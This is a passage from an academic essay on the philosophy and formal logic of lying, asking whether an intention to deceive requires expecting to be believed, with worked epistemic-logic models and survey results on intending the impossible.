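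This way of reconciling intention with expectation works for the party guest if a little more confidence is all he wants. It doesn't work for the traveller, who is lying to avoid a fine. He might be sure that his lie will raise the inspector's confidence in the theft from 1% to 10%, but he would still get the fine.

Roy Sorensen identified a more modest aim. He calls an assertion a *knowledge-lie* if the speaker wants to stop the hearer from knowing that it is untrue, but does not want the hearer to believe it. *Knowledge Lies and Group Lies* adds that the speaker need not want the hearer to stop believing the truth. Sorensen concludes that people who tell knowledge-lies do not intend to deceive.

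Suppose a witness has correctly told Ben that Max drove the van used in a burglary. Max's three cousins then come to the police station, and each tells Ben that he himself was the driver. They know Ben can't believe all three, and none of them needs Ben to believe him in particular. They want Ben not to know who drove the van, and they may be quite sure they will succeed.

Julia Staffel replied that in almost all of Sorensen's cases the liar does deceive, because the lie makes the hearer more confident of something false. Before the cousins arrive, Ben might be 95% confident that Max was driving. Afterwards he might be 60% confident that it was Max and give each cousin a 10% chance. Each cousin has made Ben more confident of a falsehood. More generally, if Ben becomes less confident that Max was driving, he must become more confident that Max was not. But if Ben is only 10% confident that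 a particular cousin was driving, he does not believe it, so on the traditional definition he has not been deceived. So part of this dispute is about how much confidence in a falsehood counts as deception.

*Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017) proposes that people who tell knowledge-lies want the hearer to stop trusting *anyone's* testimony on the question. The cousins might want Ben to decide that nobody's word about the driver can be trusted, including the original witness's. In that case they aren't offering him evidence that one of them was driving. Ben may still become more confident that Max was not the driver, and the cousins may foresee this, but it is not their aim. Whether they intend to deceive then depends on what they aim at, even though everyone can agree about what they expect.

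Knowledge-lies therefore don't show that people can intend to deceive without expecting to succeed. They do show that speakers who expect disbelief are a good test of the expectation condition only if they want to be believed and nothing less would achieve their aim. The traveller and Anna meet this requirement, but the cousins don't.

### What people say about impossible aims

Much of the argument so far depends on what sounds right to say about invented people. In *Impossible Intentions* (2021), Buckwalter, Rose and Turri asked members of the public about a harder case than Anna's long odds, in which characters believe that what they are setting out to do is impossible.

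In the first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five stories. The characters were a captured soldier facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowned swimmer, a heroin addict, a physicist working on a proof, and a man whose broken-down car was blocking in his neighbour's. Half the participants read that the character thought success was possible, and half that the character thought it was impossible. In the impossible version, the soldier says, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the character intended to succeed. The average was 6.32 in the possible version and 5.25 in the impossible version, which is still well above the midpoint of 4.

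People might have been repeating what the character said about himself instead of giving their own view. The second experiment tested this with 290 people and the story of the physicist, Sabrina. Some participants chose whether she did or did not intend to solve the proof. Of those who read that she believed it impossible, 62 of 66 (94%) said she did. Others chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". In this group, only 32 of 69 (46%) chose real intention when she believed a solution impossible, compared with 72 of 78 (92%) when she thought one possible.

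In the third experiment, with 140 people, Buckwalter and colleagues kept the second pair of answers and added one sentence to the story, saying that Sabrina cancels all her other work and puts everything she has into the proof. This time, 49 of 60 people (82%) said that she really intended to solve it when she thought it was impossible, compared with 77 of 80 (96%) when she thought it was possible.

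The rise from 46% to 82% favours the opposing view, because the added sentence describes what Sabrina does to reach her goal, not her chances of reaching it. But reading that she gives up all her other work for the proof may also have made people doubt that she really believes it is impossible. The researchers excluded 19 people who gave the wrong answer about what Sabrina believed. The sizes of the two final groups, 60 and 80, suggest that most of them had read the version in which she thought the proof impossible. Some of those who remained may have had the same doubt. The researchers themselves point out that people find it hard to accept that anything in a story is completely impossible.

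If people readily say that someone can intend the impossible, they should even more readily say that someone can intend the unlikely. The results are therefore good evidence that expecting success is not part of what the ordinary word "intend" means, and better evidence than Grice's imagined conversation about the concert, which relies on how a few sentences sound to a philosopher. They also suggest that belief has some influence, since participants were less willing to ascribe an intention whenever the character thought success impossible.

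None of the stories was about a lie, however, and most were about people trying to control their own conduct or solve a problem, not change what someone else believes. Participants also couldn't answer that the character hoped to succeed or intended only to try, the descriptions Harman and Velleman prefer. Someone who would have said that Sabrina was trying to solve the proof had to say either that she intended to solve it or that she didn't intend to. Even with better answers to choose from, a survey could show only how people use the word "intend". Bratman asks whether the state that lets people make plans and rely on them is the same state that makes Anna choose her words carefully, and people could use one word for both even if they were different.

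## Intention as a belief about what the hearer will believe

Logicians who model lying also have to decide how to treat intention. The simplest choice is to leave it out, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues do in their 2012 paper. They model a lie that the hearer takes for the truth, and their logic describes what the hearer believes afterwards.

Like theories of belief revision, their logic starts once the hearer has decided to accept what he hears, and it describes how he fits the new information in with his other beliefs. They claim that a logician can study what follows from the decision to accept separately from the decision itself, not that the decision is unimportant. The model can also leave out the speaker. She can be an outside observer who knows all the facts, in which case a lie is an announcement of something false. *True Lies* (2016), which uses the same kind of logic, also classifies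 announcements as truthful or lying according to whether their content is true.

This is a sensible way to study how lies affect people's beliefs, but it leaves out the difficulty in Anna's case, which is that she doubts whether Ben will accept her story. The logic begins after he has accepted it. Also, if the model does not include Anna, no formula can express what she expects.

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) includes the speaker in the model and gives separate rules for announcements that one agent makes to another. These rules change the hearer's beliefs about the matter and leave the speaker's alone. They are needed because Anna's lie can't be treated as an outside observer's false announcement that Anna believes she was at home. Everyone in the model accepts such an announcement, including Anna, who would come to believe her own alibi while still believing that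 she was out. The rules don't represent intention, and an agent only has to say something that she believes is false to count as lying.

### Putting the expectation into a formula

A later version of that work, van Ditmarsch's 2014 article "Dynamics of Lying", contains a suggestion for putting intention back without adding a symbol for it. Perhaps "with the intention that *b* believes *p*" just means that *a* believes that *b* will believe *p* after *a* says it. On this proposal, Anna lies to Ben with the intention to deceive him if

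B_a ¬p ∧ B_a [¡a p] B_b p

is true. The left half means that she believes she was not at home. On the right, [¡a p] B_b p means "after Anna says *p* while believing *p* false, Ben believes *p*", and the B_a in front means that Anna believes this will happen.

On this proposal, a speaker intends to deceive if and only if they expect to succeed. This is a stronger claim than most philosophers who accept the expectation condition make. Harman thinks that intending involves believing that one will succeed, but not that this belief is enough. Even Velleman, who takes an intention to be a kind of belief, adds that a desire for its fulfilment must motivate it. But the proposal lets a logician define intention using the beliefs and announcements already in the language, without adding anything new.

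To see what the formula requires of Anna, we need three rules. Write [!a p] q for "after *a* says *p* while believing *p* true, *q* is true". If the hearer is credulous, meaning that he accepts every announcement as sincere, the rules are:

1. [¡a p] B_b q ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [!a p] q)
2. [¡a p] B_a q ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_a [¡a p] q)
3. [!a p] q ↔ (B_a p → q), where *q* is a plain fact

Rule 1 covers the hearer. If Anna lies to Ben, he believes whatever he thinks would be true after a truthful announcement, because the lie looks like one to him. Rule 2 covers the speaker, who works out the consequences knowing that she is lying. It assumes that people who believe something also believe that they believe it. Under Rule 3, talking about where Anna was does not change where she was. The conditions B_a ¬p and B_a p appear on the right because a formula about what follows a lie is trivially true if the speaker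 cannot tell that lie, and likewise for a truthful announcement.

We can now simplify Anna's expectation:

1. By the hearer's rule, [¡a p] B_b p is equivalent to B_a ¬p → B_b [!a p] p.
2. By the rule for facts, [!a p] p is equivalent to B_a p → p. So [¡a p] B_b p is equivalent to B_a ¬p → B_b (B_a p → p).
3. Anna's expectation is therefore B_a (B_a ¬p → B_b (B_a p → p)).
4. Anna believes that *p* is false, and she believes that she believes this. So the condition B_a ¬p is already met in every situation compatible with her beliefs, and we can drop it.

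What remains is

B_a B_b (B_a p → p).

Anna believes that Ben believes that if she thinks she was at home, then she was. That is, she believes he trusts her to be *right* about where she was.

The formula does not mention whether Ben trusts her to be honest, because a credulous hearer always does. With such a hearer, the proposal makes a difference only if he might doubt the speaker's competence. Suppose a tipster tells a stranger that a horse will win, although he thinks it will lose. A credulous stranger will accept that the tipster thinks the horse will win, but may also think that tipsters are usually wrong. If the tipster knows this, he does not expect the stranger to believe that the horse will win, so on the proposal he does not intend to deceive the stranger about the race.

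An alibi is different, because people normally know where they were on the evening in question. If Ben takes this for granted about Anna, and she knows that he does, then B_a B_b (B_a p → p) is true and she counts as expecting success. Yet she gives herself one chance in ten, because she thinks Ben may take her for a liar. Assuming that the hearer is credulous rules out this possibility.

### Credulous and sceptical hearers

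A speaker's expectations depend on what kind of hearer she thinks she has. The economist Joel Sobel draws a similar line between lying and deception in *Lying and Deception in Games*. On his definitions, we can use a message's accepted meaning to tell whether it is a lie, but we need a model of how the audience interprets it to tell whether it is deceptive. We should therefore expect a poor model of the audience to give poor answers about deception and about what speakers intend.

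Credulous hearers are a poor model of most audiences. Van Ditmarsch illustrates them with the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has lied before. Mark, who has $300 in his account, tells a bank employee that he has $800. She assumes that her computer is wrong, apologises and gives him the money. Later, in a café, he tells his friends that he has only one arm while gesturing with both, and they commiserate.

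If such a hearer already believes the opposite of what he hears, his beliefs become inconsistent, so in the model no situation is compatible with all of them. Believing *p* means that *p* is true in every compatible situation. Since there are none, he counts as believing every proposition, including both *p* and ¬*p*.

This has a strange consequence for the student who denies cheating to a dean who has proof. Let *p* be "I did not cheat". The dean believes that *p* is false and that the student knows it. In every situation compatible with the dean's beliefs, the student does not believe *p*, so the conditional "if the student believes *p*, then *p*" is trivially true. If the student knows all this, he meets the condition B_a B_b (B_a p → p). According to the formula, he expects to be believed and so intends to deceive the dean, even though he is certain that the dean will not believe him.

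We could repair this by requiring the speaker to expect a *consistent* hearer afterwards. For a plain fact and a credulous hearer, this adds the requirement

B_a ¬B_b ¬B_a p,

which means that the speaker believes the hearer has not ruled out that the speaker believes *p*. The student fails this test because he knows that the dean has ruled it out. Anna passes it if she is sure that Ben's mind is still open, and then she again counts as expecting success.

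We could change how we model the hearer instead of adding to the formula. Van Ditmarsch also models a hearer who revises his beliefs, giving up his earlier opinion when it conflicts with what he is told. This keeps his beliefs consistent but doesn't help with Anna, because the lie still works every time. A sceptical hearer is more useful. He accepts an announcement only if it is consistent with what he already believes, and otherwise keeps the beliefs he had.

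With a sceptical Ben, we can describe an Anna who is unsure of success. She knows that Ben has spoken to the neighbour, but not exactly what the neighbour said. In some situations compatible with her beliefs, the neighbour was vague and Ben has an open mind, so he will accept her story. In others, the neighbour was definite and Ben already believes she was out, so he will reject it. She therefore does not believe that he will believe her, so on the 2014 proposal she does not intend to deceive him.

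This works only because we have turned her doubt about how Ben will react into a doubt about what he already believes. If she knew that the neighbour had been vague, a sceptical Ben would be certain to accept her story, but a real detective might be undecided about where a suspect was and still not take her word for it. Fowler, Thieme and Licato want to give robots the ability to deceive intruders, and in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes* they classify a hearer as irrational if he rejects a claim that is consistent with his beliefs. That standard would make most good detectives irrational, so it is more natural to say that the sceptical hearer is still too trusting.

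The 2012 paper also models the game Liar's Dice, whose rules allow players to say anything, true or false. In this model, nobody believes any announcement. A player who sees the others this way cannot expect them to believe a lie. So, on the belief-based definition, that player never intends to deceive anyone, however carefully they choose their lies. A speaker's view of the hearer can therefore settle whether the speaker intends to deceive, regardless of what the speaker is trying to do.

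### What the speaker says and what the hearer should believe

In Anna's case, what she says is also what she wants Ben to believe. The formula for intention uses *p* for both, which does not work for every lie.

Van Ditmarsch gives an example in which it is not raining in Seville, and a speaker tells someone "You don't know that it is raining in Seville!" The hearer would normally take this to mean that it is raining and that he doesn't know it. Let *r* be "It is raining in Seville". With belief in place of knowledge, the speaker has announced

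r ∧ ¬B_b r,

or "it is raining, and you do not believe that it is". This is a relative of the sentence in Moore's paradox. The speaker may well want the hearer to believe that it is raining, and may be sure that he will.

But the hearer cannot consistently believe the whole sentence, because he would have to believe *r* and also believe that he does not believe *r*. If he believes *r*, he also believes that he believes it, which contradicts the second belief. So if we put the whole sentence into the formula for intention, the speaker would have to expect the hearer to believe something that no consistent hearer can. Van Ditmarsch says that the lie has succeeded if the hearer believes *r*.

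The formula therefore needs one place for what the speaker says and another for what the hearer should come to believe. Let *s* be the sentence and *q* the false belief. The speaker intends to deceive the hearer about *q* by lying that *s* if

B_a ¬s ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ B_a [¡a s] B_b q

is true. In the Seville example, *s* is r ∧ ¬B_b r and *q* is just *r*.

Separating the two also lets us describe deception by telling the truth. When Mary tells John that Valentino has been sick for two weeks, she believes what she says but expects John to conclude that she hasn't seen him. We only have to replace the lying announcement with a truthful one:

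B_a s ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ B_a [!a s] B_b q.

In some lies, the speaker has no such second belief to aim at. Van Ditmarsch imagines wanting to talk to a colleague about another colleague's divorce, which both of them know about but have never discussed. Since the colleague may not want to admit knowing, "You may not know that she is getting divorced" is a more tactful opening than "You know that she is getting divorced". Van Ditmarsch calls the tactful version a lie, because the speaker is sure that the colleague knows. But the speaker cannot expect to be believed, because the colleague is in a good position to judge what he himself knows. The speaker makes the remark to let him choose whether to admit knowing. On the belief-based account of intention, the speaker does not intend to deceive him about what he knows, which seems right. But an account based on aims gives the same answer, because the speaker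 isn't trying to deceive him about that.

### A lie in a number puzzle

A better test would be a speaker who wants to be believed but does not know whether they will be. Van Ditmarsch describes one in a variation on a well-known puzzle about two players, Anne and Bill. The letters *a* and *b* can stand for them as well as for Anna and Ben.

Someone whispers a natural number, which may be 0, to Anne and another to Bill. Both know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3. Anne knows that Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill knows that Anne has 2 or 4, so neither can tell which number the other has.

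Anne now lies by saying, "I know your number." Whether a sceptical Bill believes her depends on his own number. If he has 3, he thinks that she has 2 or 4. With 2 she would be unsure whether he had 1 or 3, and with 4 whether he had 3 or 5. She would not know his number in either case, so he rejects what she says. If he has 1, he thinks that she has 0 or 2. With 0 she would know his number, since it could only be 1. He believes her and wrongly concludes that she has 0.

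The table gives the result for four pairs of numbers.

| Anne's number | Bill's number | Is "I know your number" a lie? | Does a sceptical Bill believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes, and he rightly concludes that Anne has 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes, and he wrongly concludes that Anne has 0 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | No |

Anne has 2, so her beliefs are compatible with both middle rows, and the lie works in only one of them. Let *k* be "Anne knows Bill's number". The formula B_a [¡a k] B_b k is false, because she does not believe that Bill will believe her. According to the 2014 proposal, she therefore does not intend to deceive him.

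This verdict is hard to accept if Anne speaks in order to make Bill think that she has 0, knowing that this will work if he has 1. Nobody who opens the game with the lie "I know your number" can meet the proposal's condition for intending to deceive. A player with 1, or with 3 or more, can work out that the other player will see through it. A player with 2 has a chance of success but can never be sure of it.

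If Bill were credulous instead, the verdict would be reversed, but for a bad reason. When he has 3, Anne's announcement would contradict what he believes, so his beliefs would become inconsistent and he would count as believing everything, including *k*. The formula would then be true, and Anne would be certain of success. But when van Ditmarsch works through this case, Bill responds to his inconsistent beliefs with "That's a lie", which a successful liar would not expect to hear.

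Bill can tell a similar lie and be believed. Suppose that Anne begins by truthfully saying, "I do not know your number", which rules out her having 0. Bill, who still has 3, falsely replies, "I know your number." He thinks that she has 2 or 4. If she has 4, she will work out that he is lying. If she has 2, she will think it possible that he has 1, since a player with 1 would now know that she had 2. She does have 2, so she believes him, concludes that his number is 1 and announces that she knows it. She is mistaken, but Bill learns from her announcement that she has 2, so his claim to know her number is now true.

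Bill did not know beforehand that the lie would work, so under the proposal he did not intend to deceive Anne, even though she believes him for a reason he could have predicted. As with Anna's alibi, the traditional definition then seems to imply that Bill has not deceived Anne.

### Weakening the expectation

An obvious repair is to require only that the speaker thinks success possible. For Anne this gives

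¬B_a [¡a k] ¬B_b k,

which means that she does not believe that Bill will fail to believe her. The formula is true when she has 2, because Bill might have 1. It would be false if she had 4, since she could then work out that Bill would reject the lie whether he had 3 or 5. This seems to be the right place to draw the line between the two cases. Bill's lie to Anne also passes, and so does Anna's alibi if she thinks that the neighbour may have been vague.

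Van Ditmarsch considers whether lying should require that the hearer thinks the statement might be true, or at least that the speaker believes the hearer thinks so. He rejects both requirements because we may still call something a lie when the speaker does not know whether they hold. For example, when Anne's number is 2, she does not know whether Bill has ruled out that she knows his number. The argument is about lying rather than intention, but if Anne is lying and lying includes an intention to be believed, she must be able to have that intention without being sure that Bill will believe her.

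Requiring Anne to think it "likely" rather than "possible" that Bill will believe her would not fit the puzzle well. If she thinks that Bill is equally likely to have 1 or 3, her lie has an even chance of being believed. Under this requirement, she would gain or lose the intention to deceive him as soon as she had the slightest reason to favour one number over the other.

The weak version includes people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a host jokes to a nervous guest that the soup is poisoned, and is a little worried that the guest will take him seriously. In this notation he has made a lying announcement, because he has said something he believes is false. He also thinks it possible that the guest will believe him, so he meets the weak condition, even though he hopes the guest will not. The suspect who gives a false alibi only to have something on the record meets it as well.

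The original, stronger condition excludes the host as long as he thinks that the guest will probably get the joke. But it excludes both him and Anne because neither is sure of being believed. Anne should count as intending to deceive and the host should not, yet both think that the hearer may or may not believe what they say. Changing how strongly a speaker must expect to be believed therefore cannot separate them. The difference is that Anne speaks in order to be believed and the host doesn't.

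### Deception as causing a belief

The formula B_a [¡a p] B_b p has another gap, because it covers what the hearer will believe after the announcement, whether or not the announcement is the reason he believes it. If Ben already believes that Anna was at home, then he trivially believes that she was at home if she thinks so. So if Anna knows that he is already convinced, she meets the condition whatever she intends. She might repeat the alibi only because he has asked her to confirm it for the record, and be sure that this won't affect what he thinks.

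The logician Chiaki Sakama's formal accounts of deception pay more attention to what causes the false belief. His 2015 account builds on van Ditmarsch's announcements between agents. As Fowler and colleagues describe this account, an act counts as deception only if it succeeds, and in deception by lying the hearer comes to believe something false because he thinks the speaker is truthful. The false belief can therefore differ from what the speaker says, as in the Seville example. The account deals mainly with credulous hearers, and Fowler and colleagues doubt that deceiving such hearers is worth studying, because they believe whatever they are told. This objection is fair when applied to the intention to deceive, since a speaker's doubts about success are hard to study if hearers never resist. It is less damaging to an account of deception itself, which has to describe only cases where the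 lie has worked.

Sakama (2021), in *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic*, explicitly models deception as a causal relation between a speaker's utterance and the hearer's beliefs. He distinguishes four ways of deceiving: by lying, by bluffing, by telling the truth and by omission. (In van Ditmarsch's logic, a bluffer says something without believing either that it is true or that it is false.) *Intentional* deception is a further category, in which the deceiver acts with intent to deceive.

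So Sakama does not make intention part of deception in general. His account is closer to the looser definition, under which Steffi deceives Paul about the "Lewis" lecture without meaning to. It also covers what he calls indirect deception, where false information passes from one person to another. If Ben believes Anna's alibi and repeats it to a colleague who believes it too, the colleague's false belief goes back to Anna's lie, even if she has never heard of him. That she caused his belief does not settle whether she intended it.

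The obvious way to express intention as a belief in this framework is to say that the speaker believes her utterance *will cause* the hearer to have the false belief. This would handle Anna's repeated alibi, since she does not think her words will cause Ben to believe what he already believes. But it would still exclude Anne in the number puzzle, who believes only that her words might cause the false belief.

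Deception by omission is a problem for any definition that relies on announcements. A seller who keeps quiet about a leaking roof makes no statement, so there is no *s* to put into [¡a s]. Van Ditmarsch points out that people can lie by doing nothing. In a puzzle about muddy children, everyone knows that a child must step forward if she knows she is muddy. If she knows and stays where she is, she has in effect announced that she doesn't know. The seller's silence might also count as an announcement if the buyer had said, "Stop me if anything is wrong with the roof." Without a shared rule like this, it is unclear what the seller announces by keeping quiet.

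Sakama's earlier work treated the intention to deceive as separate from the speaker's beliefs. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) uses a logic of action and belief to formalise the kinds of deception that Chisholm and Feehan had described informally. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a survey of such definitions, counts eight of them, each with a version that includes an intention and one that does not. The intention is a separate clause, I_a B_b p in the notation used here, meaning that *a* intends *b* to believe *p*. The clause that *a* believes *p* false appears in both versions. A logician can therefore add or remove the intention without changing the speaker's belief about *p*, which is not possible if the intention is just another of the speaker's beliefs about what will follow.

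### Do truthful speakers intend belief?

In the 2014 article, van Ditmarsch also asks why definitions mention the intention to be believed only for liars. Someone who says what she thinks is true usually wants to be believed too, but nobody seems to mention that intention when describing truthful speakers.

Some logics do include such an intention. The 2016 survey describes a definition of deception in which the speaker communicates some evidence that he believes and intends the hearer to believe it too. He also intends the hearer to come to believe something else, which the speaker does not believe. Mary's remark about Valentino's illness fits this pattern, because she can mislead John only if he accepts the truth she tells him. Sakama and colleagues, whose logical language has a symbol for intending, likewise allow for intentional sincere communication.

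The survey's definition also includes an expectation, but a weaker one than the belief-based proposal requires. The speaker expects only that the hearer does not already believe the opposite of the intended conclusion. The speaker can be right about this and still fail to deceive, since a hearer who does not believe the opposite may still not draw the conclusion. So in this logic the speaker's intention and expectation are separate conditions.

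Outside logic, Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning" gives intention an even larger role in truthful speech. On his account, a speaker who means something by a statement, whether honest or a lie, typically intends the hearer to form a belief, partly because the hearer recognises that intention.

The belief-based proposal also treats liars and truthful speakers alike. For a truthful speaker, the corresponding formula is

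B_a p ∧ B_a [!a p] B_b p.

With a credulous hearer, we can simplify the right half as before, and once B_a p is true it again reduces to B_a B_b (B_a p → p). An honest suspect and a lying one therefore both expect Ben to trust that they are right about where they were, and differ only in whether they believe what they are telling him.

Although truthful speakers have the same intention, definitions of lying probably mention it because saying something one believes false is not enough for lying. The host who jokes about the soup does that, and so does an actor on stage. On the traditional definition that Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the liar differs from these speakers in intending the hearer to believe the statement. There is less need to mention the intention in a definition of truthfulness, because a person who says what she believes has told the truth as she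 sees it, whether or not she cares what the hearer thinks.

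## Intention as a separate operator

Anne in the number puzzle speaks in order to be believed, and the host who jokes about the soup does not. A logician can express this difference directly by adding a symbol for intending to the language. Sakama and colleagues use a logic with three kinds of operator, which has I_a p for "*a* intends that *p*" and C_ab p for "*a* communicates *p* to *b*" in addition to B_a p.

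The two new operators work like the belief operator. I_a p is true if *p* holds in every situation compatible with *a*'s intentions, and C_ab p is true if *p* holds in every situation compatible with what *a* has communicated to *b*. Communication need not be speech, and *b* receives it as soon as *a* produces it.

### The rules of the logic

Belief follows the usual rules. Like beliefs, intentions and communications must be consistent and include whatever follows logically from them. If Anna communicates that she was at home watching television, she also communicates that she was at home.

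The logic also has bridge axioms, which are rules linking two operators:

- I_a q → B_a I_a q, and ¬I_a q → B_a ¬I_a q
- C_ab q → B_a C_ab q, and ¬C_ab q → B_a ¬C_ab q
- C_ab q → I_a C_ab q, and ¬C_ab q → I_a ¬C_ab q

People are therefore right about what they intend and what they communicate, and they communicate only what they intend to. The last rule is surprisingly strong, because it implies that if Anna doesn't mention the price of bread to Ben, she intends not to mention it.

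No rule allows B_a q to be inferred from I_a q. Someone who intends a result must believe that they intend it, but need not believe it will happen.

Sakama and colleagues then define lying as

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p.

Anna lies to Ben if she communicates to him that she was at home, believes that she was not, and intends him to believe that she was. This follows the traditional definition of lying, with separate symbols for communicating, believing and intending. The logic's rules imply that liars always believe they are lying.

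### What the operator adds

If we keep the communication and the intention fixed and vary what the speaker believes about *p*, we get three cases. A speaker who believes *p* false is lying. One who believes *p* true is engaged in what Sakama and colleagues call intentional sincere communication:

C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p.

A speaker who believes neither produces intentional "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They prove that these are the only possibilities when someone communicates *p* and intends the hearer to believe it. This fits van Ditmarsch's remark that truthful speakers, too, usually want to be believed.

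We can also keep the belief fixed and vary the intention. Sakama and colleagues describe a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who advises clients to buy stocks without having any view on whether they should. The consultant wants clients to think the advice is expert, but doesn't care whether they believe the advice itself. A salesperson on commission who knows nothing about a product also has no view on its quality, but wants the customer to believe it is good. The formula I_a B_b p is true of the salesperson but not of the consultant. It is likewise true of Anna but not of the suspect who gives a false alibi just to have something on the record.

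The operator also helps with silence, which was a problem for definitions based on announcements. With *r* for "the roof leaks", Sakama and colleagues can describe the seller who keeps quiet about a leaking roof as withholding information:

¬C_ab r ∧ B_a r ∧ I_a ¬B_b r.

The seller believes that the roof leaks, does not communicate this, and intends the buyer not to believe it. A separate operator for intention also makes rival definitions easier to compare. In *Logical Definitions of Lying*, Sakama (2011) uses operators for belief and intention to formulate twelve definitions that Mahon had discussed.

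### The crime boss

In an example from Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a crime boss called Maximilian secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informer. He tells Alessandro that there are no informers in his organisation. Maximilian wants Alessandro to think that Maximilian believes this. He is not trying to make Alessandro believe it, since he thinks Alessandro is an informer and so knows it is false.

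Let *a* be Maximilian, *b* Alessandro and *p* "there are no informers in the organisation". Then I_a B_b p is false and I_a B_b B_a p is true. On the traditional definition, Maximilian is attempting to deceive Alessandro but is not lying to him. Sakama and colleagues therefore give a second definition:

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p.

Following Mahon, they also allow a broader definition on which either intention is enough for lying.

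The two definitions are closely related. People who state something normally also communicate that they believe it. If Maximilian does this, he communicates B_a p, which he knows to be false, and he intends Alessandro to believe it. He then meets the original definition with B_a p in place of *p*, so he is telling an ordinary lie about his own beliefs.

The opposite case is harder to imagine, but some philosophers take it seriously. Suppose Harry falsely tells Michael that he has no change in his pocket. Harry intends Michael to believe this, but does not intend Michael to think that Harry believes it. Frankfurt denies that Harry is lying. Anna, by contrast, has both intentions, because she wants Ben to think she is sincere and therefore believe her story.

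Maximilian's case shows that we need to specify which belief the speaker aims at. It doesn't show whether aiming requires expecting, because he neither aims to make Alessandro believe that there are no informers nor expects him to. It also doesn't show that we need an intention operator, because the belief-based formula had separate places for what the speaker says and what the hearer should believe, and we could put B_a p in the second.

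### Lies told for a further objective

People usually lie because they want something beyond being believed. Sakama and colleagues say that *a* lies to *b* that *s* with the objective *q* if

I_a B_b q ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b (s → q) ∧ B_a ¬s ∧ C_ab s.

In one example, a salesperson tells a customer that a product is of high quality, believing that it isn't. The salesperson wants the customer to come to believe that she will buy it. The salesperson does not think that she believes this yet, but does think that she believes she will buy the product if its quality is high.

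This definition includes a belief about the hearer, B_a B_b (s → q), but that belief is not an expectation of success. The salesperson believes that the customer connects quality with buying, but may doubt that she will accept the claim about quality. Similarly, the traveller without a ticket may be sure that the inspector lets off people whose tickets have been stolen, but think there is only a 5% chance that the inspector will believe him.

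The speaker also need not intend the hearer to believe *s*, so a "lie with an objective" is not always a lie in the traditional sense. A woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may only want the caller to realise that she can't talk now. Mahon describes a servant, Igor, who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", intending him to understand only that it is an inconvenient time. Igor is not lying on the traditional definition, but if he thinks the visitor will understand the phrase this way, he meets every condition for lying with an objective.

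### A liar who expects to fail

To show that the logic leaves open whether a liar expects to be believed, we need a model in which someone lies while believing that the lie has not worked. The model needs only two situations, *w* (the actual one) and *u*.

| | At *w* | At *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Is *p* true? | No | Yes |
| Compatible with *a*'s beliefs | *w* | *u* |
| Compatible with *b*'s beliefs | *w* | *u* |
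| Compatible with *a*'s intentions | *u* | *u* |
| Compatible with what *a* communicates to *b* | *u* | *u* |

At *w*, all three parts of the definition of lying are true:

1. Only *u* is compatible with what *a* communicates, and *p* is true there. So C_ab p is true.
2. Only *w* is compatible with *a*'s beliefs, and *p* is false there. So B_a ¬p is true.
3. Only *u* is compatible with *a*'s intentions. At *u*, only *u* is compatible with *b*'s beliefs, so *b* believes *p* there. So I_a B_b p is true.

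But at *w*, *b* does not believe *p*. Since *w* is the only situation compatible with *a*'s beliefs, B_a ¬B_b p is also true. So *a* lies to *b* while believing that *b* does not believe the lie.

We still have to check that the logic allows this model. Each row of links must lead from every situation to at least one situation, so that nobody's beliefs, intentions or communications are inconsistent, and each does. The rules about knowing one's own beliefs hold because each person's beliefs link a situation only to itself. The bridge axioms require *a*'s intentions and communications to be the same in any two situations that *a*'s beliefs connect. This holds trivially, because *a*'s beliefs never connect two different situations. Finally, *a*'s communications must be the same in any two situations that *a*'s intentions connect, and they are the same everywhere. (For the remaining operators,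 we can let *b*'s intentions and communications match *b*'s beliefs, and let what *a* communicates to herself match what she communicates to *b*.)

The logic therefore permits more than Anna's case requires, because *a* is certain of failing and Anna only thinks she probably will. It could also describe Sabrina, the physicist who sets out to complete a proof she thinks impossible.

Oddly, though, in this model Anna intends *p* to be true as well as intending Ben to believe it. If *p* is "Anna was at home", the only situation compatible with her intentions is one in which she really was at home, so she doesn't intend Ben's belief to be *false*. The definition of lying does not prevent this, because its requirements that she believe *p* false and that she intend Ben to believe *p* are separate clauses.

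### Adding a rule about expectation

Because the existing rules leave the matter open, a logician can settle it by adding another bridge axiom. Two candidates correspond to the positions of Harman and Bratman:

- **Belief bridge:** I_a q → B_a q. Whoever intends something believes it.
- **Consistency bridge:** I_a q → ¬B_a ¬q. Whoever intends something does not believe it false.

The belief bridge requires every situation compatible with a person's beliefs to be compatible with their intentions, and the consistency bridge requires at least one situation to be compatible with both. The two-situation model violates both bridges because at *w* the only situation compatible with *a*'s beliefs is *w*, and the only one compatible with her intentions is *u*.

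We can represent Anna by adding a situation *v* in which she was not at home but Ben believes she was. This also removes the odd feature of the first model.

| | At *w* | At *v* | At *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anna at home? | No | No | Yes |
| Compatible with Anna's beliefs | *w*, *v* | *w*, *v* | *u* |
| Compatible with Ben's beliefs | *w* | *u* | *u* |
| Compatible with Anna's intentions | *v*, *u* | *v*, *u* | *v*, *u* |
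| Compatible with what Anna tells Ben | *u* | *u* | *u* |

At *w*, Anna is still lying. Her beliefs are now compatible with both failure (*w*) and success (*v*), so she believes neither that Ben believes her nor that he doesn't. Her intentions are compatible with the two situations in which he believes her, one where she was at home and one where she wasn't. The model satisfies the consistency bridge, because *v* is compatible with both her beliefs and her intentions. It violates the belief bridge, because *w* is compatible with her beliefs but not with her intentions.

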